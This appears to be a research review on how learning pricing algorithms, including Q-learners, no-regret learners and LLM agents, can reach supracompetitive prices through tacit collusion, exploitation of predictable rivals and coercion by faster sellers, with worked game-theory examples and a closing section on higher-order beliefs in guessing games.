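# How learning agents in shared markets exploit and coordinate on each other's predictable reactions

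## Background: price competition, tacit collusion and learning algorithms

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to set prices, usually to maximise the seller's profit. Much of this software reads competitors' prices and reacts to them. Joseph Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, imagines two online booksellers whose managers each hand pricing over to a program that tries out pricing rules and keeps whatever earns most. Neither manager knows that the other has done the same or understands how the program works. Profits dip at first, but then prices and profits rise together, and both managers decide to keep the software.

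Harrington's story is hypothetical, but pricing software is common. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that by 2015 algorithms helped set prices for about a third of the 1,600 top products on Amazon. More recently, Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted pricing tools built on generative AI, according to *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024, since updated).

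When each seller's software learns how the other responds, prices might end up high, as in Harrington's story, fall to the competitive level, or never settle. Prices can also fail to settle without any learning. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, a 2011 post by the biologist Michael Eisen, describes two Amazon sellers of the same out-of-print textbook. Once a day, the first seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, and the second seller's price then rose to 1.270589 times the first's. Together, these adjustments raised prices by about 27% a day, doubling them roughly every three days. The price passed 23 million dollars before someone stepped in and the cheaper copy dropped to 106 dollars. Eisen and his colleagues, who could predict the prices to the fifth digit, also began to wonder how an outsider might exploit the sellers.

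Each of those sellers followed a fixed reaction function, a rule that sets its next price from its rival's price. Simple multiplication is enough to predict prices when the rules are fixed, but prediction is much harder when the rules change through experience. Bichler and colleagues found no comprehensive theory of when learning algorithms reach competitive prices, collusion, price cycles or chaos. Researchers have therefore relied heavily on experiments in one small model market.

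### The standard pricing game

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put learning algorithms into a market with two sellers of similar products. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, call this market the standard benchmark of the field. In each round both sellers choose a price at the same moment. Every potential buyer then takes one of the two products or buys nothing. Seller i's share of the buyers follows the logit formula, which economists use widely to model choice between similar goods:

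$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu} + e^{(a-p_2)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

Here a is the quality of each product, set at 2, and a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing, set at 0. The parameter μ, set at 0.25, measures how different the two products seem to buyers. As μ approaches zero, the products become perfect substitutes and the cheaper one takes every sale. (Nisan and Zerah use μ for the inverse of this parameter.) Each unit costs c = 1 to supply, so a seller's profit per round is (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ.

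A seller who raises its price earns more on each sale but loses some buyers. For a seller acting alone, the best margin over cost is μ/(1 − q), where q is its own share. When both sellers set this margin, the price is about 1.47. This is the competitive price, the Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, because neither seller gains by changing only its own price. A single owner of both products would lose only the buyers who leave the market, since those who switch products still pay the same owner. The best margin is then μ/(1 − 2q), which gives a price of about 1.93. This is the monopoly price, which maximises joint profit. Any price above 1.47 is supracompetitive, whatever its cause.

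| Situation | Seller's price | Rival's price | Seller's share of buyers | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both competitive | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.471 | 0.223 |
| Both at monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.365 | 0.337 |
| Seller undercuts as well as it can | 1.66 | 1.925 | 0.62 | 0.412 |
| Seller is the one undercut | 1.925 | 1.66 | 0.22 | 0.201 |

If the two sellers start at the monopoly price and take turns choosing the price that earns most against the other's current one, the first cuts to 1.66, the second to 1.55, and the first to 1.51. Each step closes more than half of the remaining distance to 1.47, so short-sighted repricing in this market leads to competition. The Amazon pair's prices spiralled upward because their two rules together multiplied every price by more than one.

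To compare results, researchers use a collusion index that runs from 0 at the competitive outcome to 1 at the monopoly outcome. Calvano and colleagues define it in profit:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi}-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}$$

The bar marks the sellers' average profit, N the competitive benchmark and M the monopoly one. Other studies put prices in place of profits:

$$\Delta^p = \frac{\bar{p}-p^N}{p^M-p^N}$$

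The two versions can give very different numbers for the same market. If both sellers charge 1.70, halfway between the benchmarks, the price index is 0.50 but the profit index is about 0.71, because price increases near the competitive price add far more profit than increases near the monopoly price. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reports a price index of 0.67 in a replication of Calvano and colleagues' market. This agrees with the original profit index of about 0.85, since two sellers who both charged the price corresponding to that price index would have a profit index of about 0.87.

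Above the monopoly price, the price index keeps rising while the profit index falls. If two sellers both charge 2.35, they lose so many buyers that each earns 0.223, the same as under competition. The profit index is then zero, while the price index is close to 2. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, reports both indices because a low profit index can mean either low prices or prices far above the monopoly level.

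### Why a seller would hold a high price

In a single round, a seller whose rival charges 1.925 does best by undercutting, which raises its profit from 0.337 to 0.412. If the sellers meet repeatedly, the rival can respond in later rounds. Harrington describes the simplest such arrangement, a trigger strategy, in which sellers charge the high price until someone cuts, then charge the competitive price forever. This is one type of punishment strategy, in which sellers respond to a price cut with low prices so that cutting is unprofitable.

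Whether the threat works depends on how much a seller cares about later rounds. Let the discount factor δ be the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. A seller who holds the monopoly price for ever collects π^M in every round, worth π^M/(1 − δ) in total. A seller who cuts collects the undercutting profit π^D once and the competitive profit π^N from then on. Holding is at least as good if

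$$\frac{\pi^M}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; \pi^D + \frac{\delta\,\pi^N}{1-\delta} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \delta \;\ge\; \frac{\pi^D-\pi^M}{\pi^D-\pi^N}$$

With unrounded profits, the right-hand side is 0.0742/0.1888, or about 0.39. The threat is also credible, because charging the competitive price is each seller's best reply when it expects the other to do the same, so neither gives up profit by carrying out the punishment.

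The threshold depends on the number of sellers and the type of demand. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) derive a threshold of one half for two sellers of identical products in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission. With n sellers it is 1 − 1/n, because each seller has a smaller share of the joint profit to lose and more customers to take from rivals. This effect is weaker under logit demand but still present. In Lee's version of the game with four sellers, where the benchmarks are 1.33 and 2.05, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.56.

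Simulations usually set δ at 0.95, far above any of these values. At 0.95 the undercutter gains 0.074 today and loses future profits worth about 2.18. Punishment doesn't have to be permanent to deter undercutting, because the undercutter would lose 0.109 from a single round at the competitive price followed by a return to the monopoly price. A δ of 0.95 corresponds to an interest rate of about 5% per round, so it isn't an especially patient setting. Bichler and colleagues cite a report that by 2018 the average Amazon price changed every ten minutes, and a firm hardly discounts at all over ten minutes. If sellers can see each other's price cuts promptly, impatience is unlikely to keep pricing software competitive.

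Patience makes high prices possible but doesn't guarantee them. At δ = 0.95, always charging the competitive price is also an equilibrium, as are many pricing patterns in between. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that theory offers little help in predicting which of these an industry will reach. Human managers might settle on one by talking or by choosing an obvious round number, while for software the outcome depends on how it learns.

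### How learning agents choose prices

The algorithm in most of the early experiments is Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from rewards. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s,a), for each action a in each situation s. The number estimates the total discounted profit that will follow from taking that action there. In Calvano and colleagues' baseline an action is one of 15 prices and a situation is the pair of prices from the previous round, so the table has 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells. After each round the agent revises the one cell it has just used:

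$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

The learning rate α sets how much weight new experience gets relative to the old estimate, π is the profit just earned, and s′ is the situation after the round.

In an example with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, both sellers charged about 1.93 last round. In one agent's table, cutting to 1.66 has a value of 6.00 and holding has a value of 5.98. (For scale, earning the monopoly profit for ever is worth 6.75 and earning the competitive profit for ever is worth 4.46.) The agent cuts and earns 0.41. Its best table entry for the resulting situation is only 5.60, because the rival charged low prices after that situation arose in earlier rounds. The new estimate for cutting is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.41 + 0.95 × 5.60) = 5.96, which is below the value of holding, even though the cut earned more in that round than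 holding would have.

The effect comes entirely from the term that carries over the value of the next situation. If δ were zero, the agent would take only the 0.41 into account. Nisan and Zerah identify this foresight as what allows Q-learners to collude. The rule does not refer to the rival's profit, retaliation or cooperation.

An agent that always took the action with the highest value might never find out what the others are worth, so it also experiments. In Calvano and colleagues' design, it picks a price at random with probability e^(−βt) in round t. With β at 4 × 10⁻⁶, a setting they study in detail, this probability is still about two-thirds after 100,000 rounds but less than 2% after a million. Learning is slow because each round updates only one cell. Mathematicians have shown that, under certain conditions, Q-learning finds the best policy for a single agent in an unchanging environment.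 That guarantee doesn't apply when a rival is also learning, because the rival's behavior changes.

Fish and colleagues use agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Unlike Q-learners, these agents have no table of values and get no training in the market. In every round the model receives a written instruction to maximise long-run profit, the cost per unit, up to 100 rounds of past prices with its own sales and profits, and the notes it wrote in the previous round. It replies with a price and new notes. Whatever the model does about price wars in round one comes from its general training. A run lasts 300 rounds, whereas Q-learners need hundreds of thousands.

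### High prices, tacit collusion and agreement

A price of 1.80 in this market could have several causes, and some definitions of collusion cover more of them than others. Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion broadly, requiring only that learning algorithms produce supracompetitive outcomes that no human designed them to produce. Harrington reserves the word for strategies that reward sellers for keeping to the high price and punish them for leaving it. Harrington points out that a government price floor can also hold prices above the competitive level, and nobody would call that collusion.

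When learning algorithms charge high prices without colluding, the reason is usually bad learning. An agent that has experimented too little may keep its price high because it has never discovered that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues raise this doubt about an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, where agents without memory, and therefore unable to punish a rival, held back output even more than agents with memory. A seller with better software could profitably undercut a high price that results from bad learning, but would leave the price alone if its rival would retaliate. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to force a price cut and work out whether it would have been profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso dispute that the best-known simulated cases pass this test.

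In this report, tacit collusion means that sellers keep prices above the competitive level because of how they expect each other to respond, without any agreement or communication. The trigger strategy counts as tacit collusion if each seller arrives at it alone. It would probably also be lawful, since, as Harrington explains, competition law in the United States and the European Union prohibits agreements to limit competition, and courts have nearly always wanted evidence that the firms communicated. Sellers can also use software to run an ordinary cartel. Bichler and colleagues mention a British investigation into online poster sellers who had formed a cartel and used simple pricing algorithms to coordinate their prices on Amazon.

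## Theory: how one firm profits from a rival whose reactions it can predict

A trigger strategy keeps prices high only if both sellers are patient and each expects the other to retaliate. But a single far-sighted seller can keep prices high if it can predict how its rival will react. Pricing software makes a rival easier to predict, because a firm that installs it usually follows the same rule until someone changes the settings. Economists call this commitment. The firm binds itself to a rule for some time, so rivals can learn the rule and respond to it.

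Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, use a simple market where the effect is easy to calculate. Neither seller has any costs, and seller i sells

$$q_i = 1 - 0.75\,p_i + 0.5\,p_j$$

units. The competitive price is 1 and the monopoly price is 2. Suppose seller B's software always charges whatever earns most against seller A's current price, which works out at (2 + p_A)/3. If A takes B's price as given, both charge 1 and earn 0.75. If A knows B's rule, it can count on B to follow it upward, so it charges 1.14. B then charges 1.05, and A earns 0.76 while B earns 0.82.

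B raises its price after A does because prices in this market are strategic complements, meaning that when one seller charges more, charging more becomes more attractive to the other. Both sellers gain at their customers' expense, and B gains more than A even though B is the predictable one.

### Playing against a no-regret learner

B's rule in that example never changes. Computer scientists have studied the same problem for rivals that learn, and they usually judge a learning algorithm by its regret. Let x_t be the learner's action in round t, y_t the other player's action, and u the learner's profit. After T rounds,

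$$\text{regret} = \max_{x}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(x,y_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(x_t,y_t)$$

Regret is the extra profit a learner would have made by playing the best single action in every round, chosen in hindsight. The comparison holds the rival's actions fixed, as if the rival would have charged the same prices no matter what the learner did. A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever the rival does.

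Swap regret is a stricter measure. It allows the learner, in hindsight, to replace each action with a different one wherever it occurred:

$$\text{swap regret} = \max_{f}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(f(x_t),y_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(x_t,y_t)$$

Suppose a seller charged 1.50 in half the rounds and 1.80 in the other half. Ordinary regret compares its profit with what it would have earned by charging one price throughout. Swap regret also compares it with, for example, what the seller would have earned by charging 1.70 whenever it charged 1.80 and leaving the 1.50 rounds unchanged. A no-swap-regret learner is one whose average swap regret shrinks towards zero.

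Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, work out how much a player, whom they call the optimizer, can earn if it knows that it faces a no-regret learner. They compare this with the Stackelberg value, V, which is the most the optimizer could earn in a single round by announcing a strategy first, possibly a random mix of actions, and letting the other player give its best reply.

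The optimizer can earn an average per round as close to V as it likes against any no-regret learner that has no redundant actions. It adjusts its mix of actions slightly so that one reply is strictly best for the learner, then plays that mix every round. Any other reply adds to the learner's regret, so such replies must become rare.

Against a no-swap-regret learner, the optimizer can't earn more than V in the long run, whatever its strategy. If we group the rounds by the learner's action, the action in each group must be close to a best reply to the optimizer's average behavior in those rounds, since otherwise the learner would have done better by swapping it for another. So the optimizer earns at most about V in every group. The same limit holds for any no-regret learner with only two actions, because no regret then implies no swap regret.

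With three or more actions, the optimizer can sometimes do better than V. Deng and colleagues prove this for mean-based learners, which nearly always choose an action whose total payoff so far is the highest or close to it. Many popular no-regret algorithms are mean-based. Their example is the game below, with one small payoff set here to 0.01. Each cell lists the optimizer's payoff first.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
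|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer plays Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Optimizer plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer earns 0 by moving first. It can do better if the learner always picks the action with the highest running total. Suppose the optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500 rounds. After the first half, the totals are 5 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. Left then loses 1 per round, so Right overtakes it after about five rounds. Middle gains 1 per round but needs all 500 rounds to get back to 0. The learner therefore plays Right almost to the end, and the optimizer earns 2 in each of those rounds, which averages nearly 1 per round over the whole game.

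The learner has almost no regret at the end, because it earned about 0 and no single action would have earned more. Its swap regret is almost 500, because Middle would have earned 1 in each round it played Right.

Finding the best plan of this kind may be difficult. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) shows that, under a standard assumption in computer science (P ≠ NP), no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best plan in every game, even against a learner that picks the action with the best record. However, the proof concerns short games in which the best and second-best outcomes differ by one round's payoff, so a plan that is nearly optimal over a long game might still be easy to find. Researchers have also trained agents to influence how a rival learns.

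### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) applies these ideas to pricing. In its main model, two sellers with no costs serve one buyer, who will pay up to 1 and buys from the cheaper seller. The monopoly price is 1, and competition drives the price close to 0. One seller, the learner, uses a no-regret algorithm. The other, the optimizer, draws its price each round from a fixed distribution, regardless of what the learner does.

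The best fixed distribution is easiest to see if prices can take any value up to 1. Let the optimizer choose prices so that

$$\Pr(\text{price} > p) = \frac{1}{e\,p}\qquad\text{for}\quad \frac{1}{e}\le p<1$$

and put the remaining probability, 1/e or about 37%, on a price of exactly 1. If the learner charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1/(ep) and earns 1/e on average, whichever price in the range it picks. For this reason, economists call this an equal-revenue distribution. If the optimizer puts a little extra probability on the top price, the learner does best just below 1 and settles there.

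The optimizer then makes the sale whenever its own price is below the learner's, in about 63% of rounds. Its average revenue is

$$\int_{1/e}^{1} p\cdot\frac{1}{e\,p^2}\,dp=\frac{1}{e}\approx 0.37$$

so each seller earns about 0.37 and the buyer pays about 0.74 on average. A distribution that started at some other price c would earn the optimizer c·ln(1/c), which is highest at c = 1/e.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues didn't derive this formula, and they left the exact solution for a finite list of prices as an open problem. They computed the best distribution numerically for lists of up to 200 prices and found nearly the same payoffs, with an average price of about 2/e. With 100 prices, the learner is indifferent among all prices from 0.36 to 0.98.

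The optimizer doesn't need to be this precise. If it picks prices uniformly at random, the learner's best reply is 0.50, and the buyer pays 0.375 on average. The general theorem covers any no-regret learner and any optimizer that earns at least as much as it would from random pricing. It guarantees both sellers a fixed share of the monopoly revenue, however finely prices can vary. The guaranteed share is less than 1% for the optimizer, so the evidence for prices near the monopoly level is the numerical result. A version of the theorem also holds for logit demand, as long as buyers are sensitive enough to price.

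Neither seller is threatening the other, since the optimizer never reacts and the learner only tracks what has been profitable. Against a fixed distribution of prices, a no-regret learner does about as well as anyone could. If it is also a no-swap-regret learner, the theorem of Deng and colleagues rules out any better plan for the optimizer. The two algorithms are then in equilibrium, and neither firm would earn more by replacing its own. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that it may be worth reconsidering the view that collusion requires threats, which they attribute to Harrington and to Calvano and colleagues. In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), the economist Mallesh Pai points out that regulators find it very hard to object to a price with no threat or agreement behind it.

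The case resembles tacit collusion, although neither firm makes threats. In any one round, the optimizer could charge slightly less than the learner, take the whole market and earn almost 1. It doesn't, because the learner would then lower its price too. The learner's ordinary adjustment deters undercutting, even though nobody designed it as a punishment.

High prices disappear if both sellers use mean-based no-regret algorithms. The highest price in use is never the best reply, because a slightly lower one always earns more. As its past earnings fall behind, both learners abandon it, and the next price down becomes the highest in use. This continues until prices are competitive. The proof doesn't show how quickly real software would get there, because its upper limit on the number of rounds grows like k^(3k) for k possible prices. Earlier theorems established the same outcome for two no-swap-regret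 learners, which led to proposals to use swap regret as an audit test.

*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reports simulations in which two competing sellers set prices over 250,000 rounds using several learning algorithms. Prices stayed clearly above the competitive level only when both sellers used the same version of upper confidence bound, an algorithm that favors actions whose value is still uncertain.

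However, a market in which both firms are learners may not be stable. They earn almost nothing at competitive prices, and either could raise its profit to about 0.37 by switching to the fixed distribution. The other would gain just as much without switching. Even if both switched, each would earn about 0.30.

### Coercion by a faster seller

In Brown and MacKay's version of the market described at the start, seller B can change its price only at the start of each period, while seller A's software can react during the period. Let s be the share of the period that remains once A has reacted. If A reprices every 15 minutes and B every hour, s is 0.75. One software provider sells a basic version that updates prices hourly and a premium version that reacts within 90 seconds. A premium user competing against a basic user would have an s of about 0.975.

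A also has commitment, because it can change its program only occasionally. B cares only about profit in the current period, which rules out ordinary tacit collusion. A chooses a target price for each seller, p_A* and p_B*, and programs its software to charge p_A* as long as B charges p_B*. If B charges anything else, A's software switches to R_A(p), A's most profitable reply to B's actual price p. B will go along if, for every alternative price p,

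$$\pi_B(p_B^*,p_A^*)\;\ge\;(1-s)\,\pi_B(p,p_A^*)+s\,\pi_B(p,R_A(p))$$

The right-hand side is B's profit from breaking away, earned partly before A reacts and partly after. If A reacts instantly, only the profit after the reaction is left, and B's best alternative is to charge 1.14, which earns it 0.76. A can therefore demand any pair of prices that leaves B with 0.76, and it picks the pair that is best for itself.

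| Situation | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither speed nor commitment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Full commitment only | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 2.11 |
| Instant reaction only | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 2.11 |
| Both | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Full collusion | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The prices and A's profits come from Brown and MacKay. The consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, follows from the same demand system.

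Speed or commitment alone raises prices by at most 14%, while the two together roughly double them. Without commitment, B would believe A's threat but not its promise to hold its price at 1.93, because once B had charged 2.15, A would earn most by dropping to 1.38. Commitment stops A from taking this short-term profit.

Consumers do slightly worse here than under full collusion. A cartel that maximised joint profit would not push B's price above 2, because B's lost sales would outweigh A's gain. A ignores B's losses as long as B still earns 0.76, so it forces B's price up to shift customers to itself. With full commitment, this starts to happen when s exceeds about 0.8. A already earns more than its share of the cartel profit when s is above about 0.5.

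How high prices go depends on how A punishes B. If A matches B's price and reacts instantly, both end up at the monopoly price of 2. By threatening to sell at cost, A could push prices even higher than in the table. Adding competitors weakens the effect only gradually. With ten slower rivals, prices under full speed and commitment are still 18% above the competitive level.

A can profit even if B doesn't understand any of this. Brown and MacKay also consider a rival that never looks at A's price and learns by gradient steps, moving its own price in whichever direction has recently raised its profit. If both firms learned this way and set prices at the same moment, they would end up at the competitive price. The outcome changes if A reacts instantly and always charges a fixed fraction of B's price, about 0.92 in this market. If A's price stayed fixed, B would lose 0.75 units of sales for each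 unit it added to its price. Because A follows, B loses only about 0.29. Customers therefore seem less sensitive to B's price than they are, and B raises it to 1.73. A charges about 1.60 and earns roughly 1.07, a little more than its share of the cartel profit.

In a simulation with s at 0.7, prices settled after about 20 periods, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of rounds that Q-learners need. One of the two Amazon sellers in Eisen's story used a rule of this form. But A has to know demand to work out which fraction is best.

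An online marketplace can decide how quickly its sellers may reprice and which software they may use. In Brown and MacKay's example, a marketplace that cared only about its sellers' total profit would give one of them full commitment and an s of about 0.8. If it valued consumers at least as much as sellers, it would give neither seller an advantage.

### Choosing how fast to learn

*Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) models two firms using gradient learners that are certain to reach the competitive price, so the firms can't keep prices high forever. Each firm chooses only its learning rate, which it sets once, and cares about its total discounted profit along the way.

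There are two prices, high and low. In the team's numerical example, each firm earns 8 if both charge the high price and −1 if both charge the low one. If only one firm undercuts, it earns 9 and the other earns −3. The low price is always better for the firm that charges it, but by differing amounts. Undercutting a high-price rival adds 1, while matching a low-price rival adds 2. Let x and y be the probabilities that firms 1 and 2 charge the high price, and λ₁ and λ₂ their learning rates. Then

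$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-\frac{\lambda_1}{2}(2-y),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=-\frac{\lambda_2}{2}(2-x)$$

until each probability reaches zero. The term in brackets is what a firm gains on average from charging the low price. If firm 1 learns faster, x falls sooner, so firm 2 has more to gain from the low price and also moves faster. Firm 1 then has less time to profit from its rival's high prices.

When both probabilities start at 0.9 and the discount rate is 1, firm 1's best reply to a firm 2 learning rate of 1 is a rate of about 0.91. Firm 2 has the same reason to slow down, and the two firms' rates are best replies to each other when both are about 0.48. According to the equations, each firm's discounted profit then averages about 4.3, compared with 2.5 if both use a rate of 1. The fall to the low price takes about 2.5 units of time instead of 1.2.

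These payoffs make prices strategic complements, because a rival's high price makes one's own high price less costly. If cutting price gained a firm more against a high-price rival than against a low-price one, prices would be strategic substitutes. A faster firm would then slow its rival down, so each firm would want the highest learning rate available. Prices are also complements in the standard pricing game. If its sellers could charge only the competitive or the monopoly price, switching to the competitive price would add about 0.03 to a seller's profit against a monopoly-price rival and 0.10 against a competitive one. An equilibrium with slow learning also requires that a low-price firm lose enough when its rival cuts its price too.

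The equilibrium learning rate is proportional to the discount rate, so more patient firms learn more slowly. At an interest rate of 5% a year, the firms in the example would spread the fall in prices over about 50 years, so a guarantee of eventually competitive prices would do little for buyers. But the result assumes that neither firm changes its learning rate, and Askenazi-Golan and colleagues report that firms close to a stable equilibrium always prefer to learn faster. Firms that could reset their software would probably switch to a faster rate before prices finished falling.

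### When both sides anticipate

In most of these results, one side has a fixed role. In Brown and MacKay's model, firm A can coerce firm B only while B is slower. If B bought equally fast software, A would keep only the small advantage of commitment. Brown and MacKay suggest that firms might enter an arms race for speed. They also find that a far-sighted B could still go along with A's targets, but other equilibria then become possible, including ordinary tacit collusion.

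If both firms commit to pricing rules at the same moment and can never revise them, theory hardly narrows down the outcome. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), a laboratory study, each participant chooses a complete pricing rule before play starts, and every price from 2, the competitive level, to 10 can be an equilibrium.

The prediction is more definite if firms can revise their rules at different times. Salcedo (2016), in *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*, considers firms that commit to algorithms in the short run, discover each other's algorithms over time and can then replace their own. Salcedo finds that collusion is inevitable within certain parameter ranges.

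Lamba and Zhuk (2022), in *Pricing with algorithms*, explain why competitive pricing does not last in a similar model. Suppose A's software always charges the competitive price. B loses nothing by installing tit-for-tat, a rule that copies A's price. Both firms keep charging the competitive price until A can next revise its software. A then sees that B will copy any price change almost at once, so undercutting would bring A extra sales only briefly. A's best choice is to install tit-for-tat as well and start at the monopoly price.

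Lamba and Zhuk find that for linear and logit demand with two possible prices, the monopoly price is the only equilibrium outcome. With more prices, both sellers earn more than under competition, and at least one eventually earns close to the monopoly profit or more. In some of these equilibria, one seller takes more than half of the monopoly profit.

The claim that high prices are inevitable, however, depends on Lamba and Zhuk's assumption that a seller revising its software looks only at the rival's current algorithm and ignores everything that happened before. Lamba and Zhuk's (2026) *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms* drops this assumption. Without it, high prices are the only outcome if sellers put little weight on what happens after the next revision, which is the case Salcedo's main result covers. Lamba and Zhuk consider that case unrealistic. At an interest rate of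 5% a year, even a weight of one half would mean that firms revised their software only once in 20 years. With five revisions a year, the weight is about 0.99.

At realistic weights, many outcomes are possible again, including permanent competition. Lamba and Zhuk doubt that sellers would reach it, because each would need very particular beliefs about how the other would respond to an offer of tit-for-tat. In one case they computed, the sellers would have to respond by choosing the always-competitive rule 13 times in a row, then the always-monopoly rule once, and then an irregular sequence of the two.

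## Theory: beliefs about rivals' beliefs, and when mutual anticipation settles or runs away

In Lamba and Zhuk's model, the sellers would stay at the competitive price only if each held particular beliefs about how the other would respond. That response depends on the other seller's beliefs, including its beliefs about the first seller. Economists call beliefs about others' beliefs "higher-order beliefs".

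John Maynard Keynes described the problem in 1936 with a newspaper contest. Readers pick the prettiest faces from a page of photographs, and the winner is the one whose picks come closest to the average preference of all entrants. If the others pick their favorites, an entrant needs only a first-order belief about which faces they like. If the others are also trying to win, the entrant needs a second-order belief about which faces they expect people to pick, and so on to higher orders. Keynes was writing about the stock market, where a share can be worth buying at a high price if other investors will soon pay even more.

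### The two-thirds game

Keynes's contest has no unique answer, since any face can win if everyone expects it to. *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) studies a version with a unique answer, in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

One way to play is to use level-k reasoning. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and picks 50 on average. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and picks two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. In general, a level-k player assumes that everyone else is at level k − 1 and picks 50 × (2/3)^k, which gives 22.2 at level 2 and 14.8 at level 3.

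A perfectly logical player could instead rule numbers out. The average can't exceed 100, so no number above 66.7 is worth picking. If nobody picks a number above 66.7, then nothing above 44.4 is worth picking either, and repeating the argument leaves only zero. The argument requires common knowledge of rationality, which means that all players are rational, know that the others are rational, know that the others know it, and so on without end.

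Real players stop reasoning much earlier. Nagel had 67 students play the two-thirds game in four groups. Their first picks averaged about 37, almost half were close to 33 or 22, and nobody chose zero. The best pick would have been about 25, so students who reasoned two steps and picked about 22 did well.

Each group played four rounds, and the median pick fell from around 30 to 10 or less. In every round, the most common pick was two steps below the previous round's average. The students moved toward the equilibrium by repeating the same short calculation from a lower starting point, not by reasoning more deeply.

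Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues (1999), in *One, Two, (Three), Infinity*, compared three newspaper and magazine contests with about 7,900 entries in all. The average choices were 18.9, 25.5 and 22.1, and choices clustered near 33, 22 and the equilibrium. They also read the comments of 50 German entrants who had worked out the equilibrium. Of these, 29 chose a higher number anyway, doubting that everyone else would follow the same logic.

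Another 21 German entrants reported running a trial contest first, for example with friends or a school class. Half of them chose a number between 12 and 17, the range that contained the winning number in all three contests, compared with 14% of all entrants. Observing people's choices in a trial was a better guide to the winning number than deducing what rational people would choose.

### When anticipation settles

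Suppose seller A expects B to change its price by 1 and responds by changing its own price by b. B anticipates this and moves by b², A anticipates that and moves by b³, and so on. These steps can happen in the sellers' reasoning or as successive price changes in the market. The moves shrink toward zero if the absolute value of b is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

| Step | Move if b = 0.5 | Total so far | Move if b = 1.1 | Total so far |
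|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.21 | 3.31 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 1.875 | 1.331 | 4.64 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 1.94 | 1.46 | 6.11 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 1.97 | 1.61 | 7.72 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 2.00 | 2.59 | 18.53 |

The totals matter when each response adds to the previous ones, as when a fall in a share price triggers sales that push it down further. If b is below 1 in size, the total approaches

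$$1+b+b^2+b^3+\dots=\frac{1}{1-b}$$

which is 2 for b = 0.5. For b = 1.1 there is no limit.

If the two agents react with different strengths, the outcome depends on the product of their two values of b. In Brown and MacKay's example market, a seller's best reply rises by a third of any increase in its rival's price, and in the standard pricing game it rises by about 0.4 of the increase. In both cases, anticipation therefore settles quickly at the competitive price. For the two Amazon booksellers, the product was about 1.27.

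Even when b is above 1, an equilibrium in which nobody moves can exist, but it is unstable. With b = 1.1, a disturbance of 0.01 grows to more than 1 within 49 steps, and this kind of growth continues until it reaches some outside limit. Nagel also ran sessions in which the target was four-thirds of the average. Everyone choosing zero was an equilibrium there too, yet by the fourth round 68% of players chose 100, the highest number allowed.

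A negative b means that each agent wants to do less when others do more. Benhabib, Duffy and Nagel (2019), in *(De)-Anchoring Beliefs in Beauty Contest Games*, explain that the guessing game is a simplified form of many economic models, which differ mainly in the value of b. They cite experiments in which groups settled quickly when b was negative but swung widely around the equilibrium when it was positive.

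Cautious adjustment accounts for part of this difference. Suppose everyone in a large group moves only halfway from the current average to the best reply. Each round then multiplies the average's distance from equilibrium by (1 + b)/2. If b is −0.95, this factor is 0.025, so the group nearly reaches equilibrium after one round. If b is 0.95, the factor is 0.975, and that slow progress gives people time to extrapolate trends and overshoot. If b is 1.1, the distance still grows by 5% a round, so caution slows a runaway process but doesn't stop it.

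### Feedback among AI traders

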